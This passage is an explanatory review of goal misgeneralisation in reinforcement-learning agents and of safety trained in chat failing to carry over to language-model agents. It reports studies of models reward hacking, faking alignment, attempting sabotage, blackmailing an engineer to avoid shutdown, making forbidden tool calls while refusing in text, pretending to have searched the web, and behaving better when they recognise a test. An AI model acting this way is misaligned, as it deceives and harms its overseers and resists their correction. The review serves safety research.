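Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. When they did this in 2% of the levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000, agents missed the coin much less often in the test. An agent that always went right would have lost at most 2% of the available reward in that training set. Randomizing the coin in a larger share of levels reduced the misses further.

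Even the agents that had seen coins only at the end collected more coins in the test than a policy that could not see them would hit by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that its standard agent outperformed a baseline by 3.63%. The paper suggests that the agent may simply have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, so the extra coins need not mean that the agents had partly learned the right goal.

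The same paper reports that an agent trained with another method, ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), generalised correctly. This agent kept learning on the test levels but received no reward information there. As in the two-world argument, inputs without rewards cannot determine which goal is right, so some assumption in the method must favour the coin.

Agents can sometimes learn to pursue a coin without training on every position it could occupy. In a replication by Shah and co-workers, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere. In a maze, however, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse agent to find cheese in the upper right corner, and it still went to that corner when they moved the cheese. When they instead spread the cheese over a region around the corner during training, the agent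 continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

### Competent behaviour towards the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent gets low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or does nothing sensible. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous because a competent agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

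Several goals can explain the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have learned to go right or to go to the wall at the end of the level. To distinguish these goals, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which is consistent with having learned to go right.

The training algorithm also has a second component, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the component that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest estimates to states just before the wall, and a visible coin did not discernibly change its estimates. The two components had therefore learned different proxies. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right values.

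An agent can learn a proxy that matches the true goal only imperfectly in training. In another game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

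Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test that compares the probability of the agent's path under two hypotheses: that the agent pursues some reward, and that it follows an arbitrary rule linking observations to actions. On a small grid, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths to the goal's old location and 0.07 for paths where the agent moved at random until it met a memorised route. The researchers scripted these paths, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The diagnosis for CoinRun rests on observed behaviour instead.

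### Which goal the agent learns

When training rewards are consistent with several goals, the goal an agent learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to arrive at some solutions rather than others. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had generalised by colour rather than shape.

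Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents in mazes, some to reach one object and others to reach two in succession, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The preference for colour is therefore not general to such agents, and may depend on the network, the images or the particular shapes.

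The choices were also surprisingly predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and for about 90% of the pairs held out from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. An agent trained first on one target and then on another continued to favor features of the first, even if the second target lacked them. Two agents can therefore finish training on the same task and still behave differently in deployment.

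In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with different random seeds consistently learned the same wrong goal. This makes retraining with different seeds a weaker test for ambiguous training data, since a developer who retrained the agent several times might have concluded that the data determined its behaviour.

### How rare the informative levels can be

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analysed what happens when only a few training levels separate the true goal from a proxy. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and sort levels by how policies that are optimal for the proxy goal perform on the true goal:

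- In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- In a $C$-distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return for the true goal.

Suppose a mouse's true goal is to find cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can go to the corner and stay there, which is optimal for the proxy goal but earns nothing for the true goal. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in the experiments and cheese 20 steps away, the best return for the true goal is about 0.98, so the level is distinguishing for $C = 0.9$. The definition requires only that some proxy-optimal policy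 fails, even though another might visit the corner first and then fetch the cheese.

Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels are distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so suppose also that it may return any policy whose average training return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, one of these policies is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and loses more than $\beta C$ of the true return there.

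The proof constructs the policy level by level, which is possible because the policy can see which level it is in. In each distinguishing level, it follows a proxy-optimal course that loses more than $C$. In every other level, it follows any proxy-optimal course, which by definition is also optimal for the true goal. Its regret is therefore

$$\text{training regret} \le \alpha \cdot 1 + (1-\alpha)\cdot 0 = \alpha \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{deployment regret} > \beta \cdot C + (1-\beta)\cdot 0 = \beta C.$$

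With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.9$, the policy's loss is at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.9 in deployment.

The theorem shows that this failure is possible, but not how likely it is. The same arithmetic would allow a policy that stands still in every distinguishing level, since that also reduces training performance by at most $\alpha$. Agents head for the corner instead because of inductive bias, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out of their theory.

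If $\alpha$ is above zero, the failure depends on imperfect optimisation, because an exactly optimal policy makes no mistakes in any level that occurs in training, however rare. If deployment also has the same mix of distinguishing levels as training, the density ratio is at most $\beta/\alpha$, so deployment regret is at most $\beta/\alpha$ times training regret. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 1$, reducing training regret to 0.0001 guarantees a deployment regret of at most 0.01. Deployment regret therefore tends to zero as optimisation improves.

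If $\alpha = 0$, the condition $\alpha \le \varepsilon$ holds even when $\varepsilon = 0$, so a policy can be exactly optimal in training and still fail in deployment. This is the two-world problem again. If a learner finds the cheese in deployment, it is because its inductive bias happens to suit the task.

### Training against the worst choice of levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to replace average return with minimax regret. An adversary, which is another algorithm, chooses the distribution of levels $\Lambda$ on which the policy $\pi$ has the highest regret $G(\pi; \Lambda)$, and training looks for the policy that makes this maximum as small as possible:

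$$\min_{\pi}\, \max_{\Lambda}\; G(\pi; \Lambda).$$

If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary puts the cheese somewhere else. The mouse then gets little reward until it learns to look for the cheese.

Their second theorem shows that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum has a deployment regret of at most $\varepsilon$, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are, so the factor $\beta/\alpha$ no longer appears in the bound. A policy that can see the whole level can in principle be optimal in every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution the adversary could choose, including the deployment distribution.

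The adversary has to maximise regret rather than minimise return. Some generated mazes have walls all around the cheese, so every policy gets zero return in them. An adversary that minimises return can therefore fill training with unsolvable levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner task, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable for most values of $\alpha$, compared with about 18% of the mazes generated with cheese in the corner. The resulting policies performed poorly even in non-distinguishing levels. Regret is zero in an unsolvable level, so a regret-maximising adversary gains nothing by choosing it.

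The guarantee has demanding assumptions. The deployment levels must be among those the adversary can choose. The developer must be able to train in the distinguishing levels the adversary finds, which usually requires a simulator. The reward in those levels must also be correct. In CoinRun, a developer who had specified the reward as "reach the right-hand end" would gain nothing from moving the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

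The guarantee is weaker if the policy cannot see the whole level. Suppose that in some levels the cheese is behind one of two closed doors and the mouse has time to open only one. No policy can keep its worst-case regret in those levels much below 0.5. A policy could lose almost 0.5 in ordinary, fully visible levels without raising its maximum regret, so minimax training does not penalize that loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues derive a bound with an extra term for this gap and suggest that refining the objective could close it.

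### Results in three grid worlds

The experiments tested the idea in three kinds of generated maze. Distinguishing levels made up a share $\alpha$ of training and almost all of deployment. The values of $\alpha$ were 0, 100% and a range from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training, called domain randomisation, maximised average return on levels drawn from the fixed training distribution.

| Task | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed for ordinary training to learn the true goal |
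|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed separately | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

Below these shares, agents still did well in non-distinguishing levels. In distinguishing levels, they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. Their return was low there because they pursued the wrong goal rather than because they had lost skill.

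The agents often failed despite many informative examples. Each sampled level supplied 128 steps of experience, so 200 million steps covered about 1.6 million levels. In the corner task, placing the cheese at random in 1% of levels gave the agents about 16,000 such levels, which was not enough. The rare-state example rests on the assumption that one observation teaches the right response, but here an agent has to give up a rule that works in 99% of its levels, and doing so raises its average return by at most 0.01.

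The thresholds also depend on how the maze is encoded in the agent's input. To encourage the wrong goal in the dish task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues included six copies of the dish's position in the input and only one of the cheese's. With one copy of each, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small shares. Developers therefore cannot treat 1% or 10% as a safe level for other tasks.

Longer training helped a little. In the dish task, with a share of 0.1%, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. This fits the theory, since longer training should reduce $\varepsilon$. The gains were smaller at lower shares, where 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training still did not match what most adversarial methods achieved in 200 million.

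The adversarial methods store levels in which the agent seems to have high regret and train it on them repeatedly. The simpler method, prioritised level replay, can store only levels that the training distribution has produced. It therefore makes better use of the same data source, similar to importance weighting but without a known density ratio. ACCEL, a more advanced method, also randomly changes stored levels and keeps the variants with high regret. In the main experiments, these changes could do things such as move walls or the mouse, but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

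In the corner task, all the adversarial methods learned the true goal at a share of 1%, where ordinary training failed, and some succeeded at lower shares. When ACCEL had exact values for the best possible return, it was robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested. None of the main methods could find distinguishing levels at $\alpha = 0$, but ACCEL succeeded there when the researchers let it move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. This is consistent with the argument about $\alpha = 0$, because those changes create levels that the original distribution did not contain, and the simulator supplies the correct reward for them.

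The best possible return can be calculated exactly only because these mazes are small enough for a computer to solve. The practical alternative is to estimate regret as the highest return the agent has achieved in a level minus its current average there. If an agent could earn 2.9 in a level but has always earned 2.7, its regret is 0.2 but the estimate is zero. An agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal can therefore appear to have nothing left to learn.

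Because of this bias, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests task. Distinguishing levels in that task have few chests, so the agent rarely achieves a high return by chance, and the estimates of the best return are unreliable. The adversary had selected more distinguishing levels in the other tasks, but it did not do so here. Even where adversarial training worked well on average, the agent still failed when the cheese was in certain positions. Adversarial training also took roughly twice as long to run, because the agent has to play additional levels to estimate its regret.

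### The learned goal or the training distribution

Researchers disagree about what causes such failures. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider trained models that search for actions or plans that score well on some internal objective. They divide the problem of making such a model do what people want into outer alignment, which means matching the training objective to the designer's intention, and inner alignment, which means matching the model's internal objective to the training objective.

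"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. If the agent later ignores blue doors and heads for other red objects, the reward function was right but the internal objective was wrong, which would be a failure of inner alignment in the paper's terms. Langosco and colleagues' experiments do not show whether the CoinRun agent has an internal objective in this sense. The researchers define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour, and note that it can occur in a model that does not search for anything.

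The opposing argument is that training optimises average reward over a particular distribution of situations, so the objective includes both the reward function and the distribution. If a policy is optimal for that objective and still fails in deployment, the objective was a poor proxy for what the designer wanted, regardless of how the policy works internally. If the policy is not optimal for it, optimisation was incomplete. On this view, a perfectly optimised red-seeking agent is a failure of outer alignment, because the designer chose mazes in which doors and red objects coincided.

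One objection is that training never matches deployment exactly, so this definition would count almost every failure in deployment as a failure of outer alignment. Defenders of the narrower definition prefer to judge the reward function by the policies that would be optimal with unlimited data from every situation, including those in deployment. The reward for reaching a door passes that test. The reply is that the test rules out distribution shift as a cause of the failure by assuming data from deployment, when even unlimited data from the original mazes would never include a blue door.

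Much of this is a disagreement about definitions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem closely fits the distribution-based account because it does not refer to an internal objective. At $\alpha = 0$, the average training reward does not distinguish the proxy policy from the intended one. At a positive $\alpha$, the proxy policy in their proof falls short of the training optimum, so a better optimiser would not select it.

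The distribution-based account explains why a failure was possible, but it does not predict that an agent will run through a wall to continue right, or prefer a yellow gem to a red line. Brown and Young predicted such choices fairly well with a simple model of how an agent's preferences for features develop over training. The model's variables summarise behaviour, so its success is not evidence that the agents search for ways to achieve a goal.

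The two accounts also suggest different remedies. If a developer can generate distinguishing levels and reward them correctly, changing the training distribution is enough in principle, and the developer doesn't need to know what the agent has learned. If no such levels are available before deployment, the developer has to find another way to influence or detect the learned goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention two possibilities from other work: describing the task to the agent in natural language, and training it to ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

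## Language models safety-trained on chat and deployed as agents

Language models can repeat the maze agents' failure when developers train them to behave safely in one setting and people use them in another. Most safety training has taken place in chat, where developers reward the model for declining harmful requests. Companies now also run the same models as agents, which carry out long tasks by issuing commands, known as tool calls, that make other software read files, send email or run code. Unlike a harmful chat answer, which people can ignore, a harmful tool call may do damage before anyone reads it.

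If the safety data contain only chats, a model that behaves well everywhere gets the same safety reward as one that behaves well only in chats. Similarly, two mice with different goals got the same reward when every maze had its cheese in the corner. Training can produce either model, depending on what the model learned earlier and how it generalises, so researchers have to run experiments to find out which one they have.

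### A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks

The best-known experiment comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, or getting a high reward without doing the task, for example by making a program's tests report success when the program doesn't work. They told a pretrained model about such tricks through synthetic training documents or the prompt, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training.

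The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded: it reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. As a coding agent working on the project's own code, it attempted sabotage in 12% of runs.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied RLHF with ordinary chat-like prompts. The model behaved well in chat-like evaluations but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, so testing only chats would have missed the problem. Three remedies were effective: more varied safety training, preventing the cheating, and "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompt presents the cheating as acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat but does not develop the wider misbehaviour.

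The central comparison varies the kind of safety prompt but not the number, so by itself it shows a gap at only one training budget. To find out whether the gap persists, researchers would have to repeat the safety training with more and more chats and see whether misbehaviour in agentic tasks levelled off. The success of varied prompts suggests that the chats covered too narrow a range of situations, but more chats might still have closed the gap slowly.

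The researchers also arranged for the cheating to happen, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training has this result. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) looked for the effect outside Anthropic, at the UK AI Security Institute. Their results on inoculation prompting are hard to interpret because the rates of misalignment were low and the error bars were fairly wide.

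### More safety data or more varied data

Anthropic had already seen this kind of failure occur without anyone setting it up in training. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models acting as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause was a gap in safety training, rather than training that rewarded such behaviour. Nearly all of the data meant to make Claude 4 safe and helpful consisted of chats without tools. They think that in situations safety training doesn't cover well enough, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AI systems. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

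Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account, adds some evidence about the effect of more training. In a scaled-down run of the safety training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and levelled off early. This is closer to a test for a limit that persists with more training, though a plateau in one small run could also come from the optimiser or the reward.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several new datasets. The table shows the model's average rate of misbehaviour in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

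| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI acts well | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice | 3 million | about 1% |

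In the tested scenarios, nearly three times as much data cut the misbehaviour rate from about 3% to 1%. But training on close copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated assessment, where the small advice dataset produced the best overall score. The larger set of dilemmas had lowered the loss on similar dilemmas, which is only weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations.

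The advice data differed in quality as well as kind. The same pipeline gave a misbehaviour rate of 19% without its final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles. A cleaner test of variety kept the users' requests fixed and added tool definitions and more varied system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation. The model never needed the tools, but mixing these modified chats into the training data made its behaviour in the agentic scenarios improve slightly faster.

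The advice dataset contained only chat data, so chat data can improve an agent's behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic report a similar result for MSM, an extra stage of training between pretraining and fine-tuning. After MSM, fine-tuning on simple single-turn conversations improved behaviour in complex agentic tests. These results count against the idea that no learner could remove the loss without examples of safe tool use. But ordinary chat data had not been enough for Claude 4, so much also depends on the rest of the training.

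Safety training in an agentic setting also seems to last. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) covers requests that are legitimate but risky to carry out. It found that 84% of the improvement in safety remained after later training for helpfulness.

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail evaluation, whereas Opus 4 had blackmail rates of up to 96%. Haiku 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the test, which makes its score less informative. Sonnet 4.5 was also trained on such scenarios and had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out scenarios in which even the newer models would take harmful action.

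### Refusing in words and acting anyway

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five finished open-weight models from several developers on the same harmful requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The model with the lowest rate called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The versions of the requests used with tools also named specific tools, so the difference in wording may explain part of the result.

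Gupta and colleagues also looked for an internal cause. In each model, they identified a direction in the activations associated with refusal. In four of the five models, activity along this direction was weaker when tools were present, and in all five, weaker activity predicted unsafe tool calls. Restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from making any call at all.

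A model can refuse a request in its text and still make a forbidden tool call in the same exchange. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models in fields such as medicine, finance and law. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79% of the cases where its final text refused, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A system prompt that stressed safety generally reduced the problem, but 219 such cases remained across the six models. In most fields, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden, so a model also failed if it looked up a record and then declined to reveal it.

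Tool use also weakens refusals in models that process images, according to *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026). One suggested reason is that tool results accumulate and make the original request less prominent. Repeating the request just before the final answer restored some refusals, which suggests that the length and content of the context affect refusals as well as the training data does.

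None of these three studies varied the safety training, so they don't show whether more chat data would close the gap they measured. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, then measured their tool calls. Harmful calls became less common but did not disappear in three cases where the model could still use tools for harmless requests. The study used one random seed and one training recipe, so this is only preliminary evidence that refusal training in text partly transfers to tool calls.

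### Narrow error bars around the wrong quantity

A developer has to measure the gap before closing it, but test prompts can differ from deployment prompts just as training prompts can. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test cases and 10% of deployment cases. The 95% margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points with 1,000 tests and about 0.06 with 100,000. The extra tests make the estimate of the 1% test rate more precise, but both margins are far too small to include the 10% deployment rate.

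One source of such a difference is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025). Evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one reinforcement-learning run.

Test awareness could distort the measured rate of misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. As awareness rises from 2% to 20.6%, the measured rate falls from 4.9% to about 4.0%, although the model behaves no better in deployment. The real effect could be larger, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or smaller, because a model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour.

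### Testing on replayed conversations

The obvious remedy is to test models on the kind of input they will receive in deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company samples de-identified conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next response. Automated graders count various kinds of misbehaviour in these responses, and after release the same graders check the predictions against real traffic.

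The replayed conversations looked much more like deployment than traditional evaluations did. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9–100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The replayed conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on this measure and on two others. These figures measure how easily a separate copy of the model recognises tests when asked directly, not how often a model notices them while working.

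When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, replay predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For disallowed content, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts, which covered no other kind of misbehaviour. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than a comparison that Williams and colleagues had specified in advance, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay did better mainly where rates had changed substantially.

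The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real software environments. Shifts in what users asked mattered less. Without the environment errors, no prediction would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

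Agents make this problem harder because their tool calls depend on files and services that change. An unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses and gave it access to the original conversation, past tool results and a copy of the code. A model used to distinguish real transcripts from simulated ones did no better than chance. These tests used coding work by OpenAI employees, so other uses need separate checks.

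Replaying more conversations reduces the error as long as deployment resembles the recorded traffic, though finding rare failures still takes very large samples. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 90% chance of containing no example. If a new tool makes a new kind of failure possible, old conversations may contain no situation that would trigger it, and replaying more of them wouldn't help.

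Other developers use real traffic as a reference point. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in deployment. The rates were similar except on jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules. The developers expected that exception because the model sometimes points out the attempted trick. Similar rates are reassuring, but the comparison can't detect awareness that the model never puts into words.

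### How far the average reward can change

If a developer knows how much test and deployment conditions differ, a simple bound limits the resulting change in average reward. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, prove it for models that answer questions about images and may meet the same question in different formats. Let $\Delta_R$ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. For any fixed policy $\pi$ with average reward $\bar R_P(\pi)$ in the conditions that training or testing covers and $\bar R_Q(\pi)$ in deployment,

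$$\left|\bar R_Q(\pi) - \bar R_P(\pi)\right| \le \Delta_R\, d_{TV}(P, Q).$$

The total variation distance is also the share of probability that has to move to turn $P$ into $Q$, and moving it from one condition to another can change the reward by at most $\Delta_R$. This argument doesn't depend on the question format, so it also applies to chats and agentic tasks.

Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, all tests are chats, and deployment consists of 70% similar chats and 30% agentic tasks. The distance is then 0.3. A model with a perfect average reward of 1 in the tests is guaranteed an average of at least 0.7 in deployment, and gets exactly 0.7 if it gets a reward of 0 on every agentic task. More test chats would not raise this guarantee. If deployment consists entirely of agentic tasks, the distance is 1 and the guaranteed average falls to 0, the lowest possible reward.

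The bound also doesn't limit regret. A model that gives a useless answer to every request has a reward of 0 in both tests and deployment, but its regret is 1 if a better model could handle every request. Even when $P$ and $Q$ are identical, a small change in reward shows only that the model performs about as well in deployment as in tests, whether that is good or bad.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues also give a version of the two-world argument. If a share $m$ of deployment uses a format that training never included, two policies with the maximum training reward can still differ by $m\Delta_R$ in deployment.

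In experiments, training with varied prompt formats made performance more stable. On one set of medical questions, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had 48.1% accuracy, which fell to 41.4% when the prompt format changed. A model trained with five formats started slightly lower, at 45.8%, but fell only to 43.2%.

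## Retraining on deployment data: when the loss is temporary and when it is not

In most of the cases so far, the developer trained a system once and then used it somewhere else. But many developers keep training the system after release, on situations that arise in use. This changes the training distribution $P$, so loss that no amount of the old data could remove may soon disappear.

The rare state makes up 20% of deployment and never occurs in training. If each mistake adds 1 to the loss, a frozen model loses about 1,000 over 10,000 decisions. If the developer instead labels each decision correctly and retrains the model before the next one, the model guesses when the state first appears, after about five decisions, and is right from then on. The expected total loss is 0.5. If new labels take 100 decisions to reach the model, the state appears about 21 times before the model can use the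 first label for it, and the expected total loss is about 10.4.

### Low stakes

Alignment researchers have generalized this into an argument about when distribution shift can be ignored. They call a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't make much difference, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters.

Suppose that a system makes $T$ decisions. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected total value if the system gives output $y$ at step $t$ and an aligned model, one that does what its developer wants, makes every later decision. Let $\rho$ be the most that $U_t$ can differ between two outputs, which makes it the most that one decision can cost. Let $k$ be the delay before retraining: the developer can train on everything up to step $t$ in time for decision $t + k$. The target is a total loss, relative to an aligned model, of order

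$$\rho\, k \sqrt{T}.$$

| Delay $k$ | Total for $T$ = 10,000 | Per decision | Total for $T$ = 1,000,000 | Per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.1 |

The table uses $\rho = 1$ and ignores constants. For 10,000 decisions with a delay of 100, the target guarantees nothing, because the loss is at most 1 per decision and so can't exceed 10,000 in total.

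As in DAgger's guarantee, the total loss is the sum over steps of the loss from handing over control one step later. Here the system hands control to the aligned model, and the loss from delaying this at step $t$ is the average of $U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)$, where $y_t$ is the system's output and $y_t^*$ is the aligned model's.

Online learning theory then bounds the sum. Its central quantity is online regret, the learner's total loss while it is learning minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. For convex losses, a short proof shows that gradient descent keeps this small. Let $w_t$ be the parameters at step $t$, $w^*$ those of the comparison model, $g_t$ the gradient of the current loss, and $\eta$ the step size. Each update $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta g_t$ gives

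$$\|w_{t+1} - w^*\|^2 = \|w_t - w^*\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t \cdot (w_t - w^*) + \eta^2 \|g_t\|^2.$$

Convexity makes the regret at step $t$ at most $g_t \cdot (w_t - w^*)$. If gradients have length at most $G$ and the starting point is at distance $D$ from $w^*$, adding up all the steps gives

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta\, G^2 T}{2} = DG\sqrt{T} \quad \text{for } \eta = \frac{D}{G\sqrt{T}}.$$

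The proof does not depend on the distribution of the inputs, so the bound holds however and whenever they change. But the bound is relative to one fixed model, so the approximation error remains if the model class is too simple.

For convex losses, a developer can meet the target even when feedback is delayed. The developer could rotate through 100 learners, so that each makes every hundredth decision and receives feedback on it before making its next. Each learner's regret over its 100 decisions is of order $\sqrt{100} = 10$, so the total regret is of order 1,000 instead of 10,000.

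### What the argument takes for granted

Neural network losses are not convex, and nobody has proved a comparable bound for them. Supporters of the low-stakes argument expect online training to work about as well in practice, which is plausible but remains an empirical claim.

A more serious assumption is that the objective is correct on the new data. The model soon receives feedback on unfamiliar situations, so it no longer has to generalise to them by itself. One reply to the argument is that the training signal must then generalise instead, because whoever or whatever gives the feedback has to judge those situations correctly. Annotators who overlook invented facts, for example, will keep rewarding them in every new field. Sometimes nobody can give the right feedback in time, because the best decision depends on facts that emerge only years later.

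The low-stakes assumption excludes sudden, permanent damage, including a system corrupting its own training process before the developer can retrain it. A low-stakes setting can still be unsafe. If people can't understand what a system is doing, a situation can deteriorate through thousands of decisions that are each nearly harmless.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A small average loss does not make a system safe if a single mistake can cause an irrecoverable disaster. Suppose that each wrong decision has a 1% chance of causing one. Regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ allows about 100 wrong decisions in 10,000 and 1,000 in a million. The share of wrong decisions falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 37% to about 0.004%.

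Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore measure success by a product. Let $\mu_t(x, y)$ be the probability that action $y$ on input $x$ avoids catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet. The agent can ask a mentor, who shows it the action that the mentor's policy $\pi^m$ would take. If $y_t$ is the agent's action on input $x_t$, its regret is

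$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The aim is for this total, rather than an average, to approach zero as $T$ grows, while the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help also approaches zero. The agent never observes $\mu_t$, since in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was.

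The agent can learn from the mentor only if it can apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. The model's assumption of local generalisation allows this. If the agent faces input $x$ and takes the mentor's action for a similar input $x'$, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs by at most $L\|x - x'\|$, for some constant $L$, from what it would be with the mentor's action for $x$.

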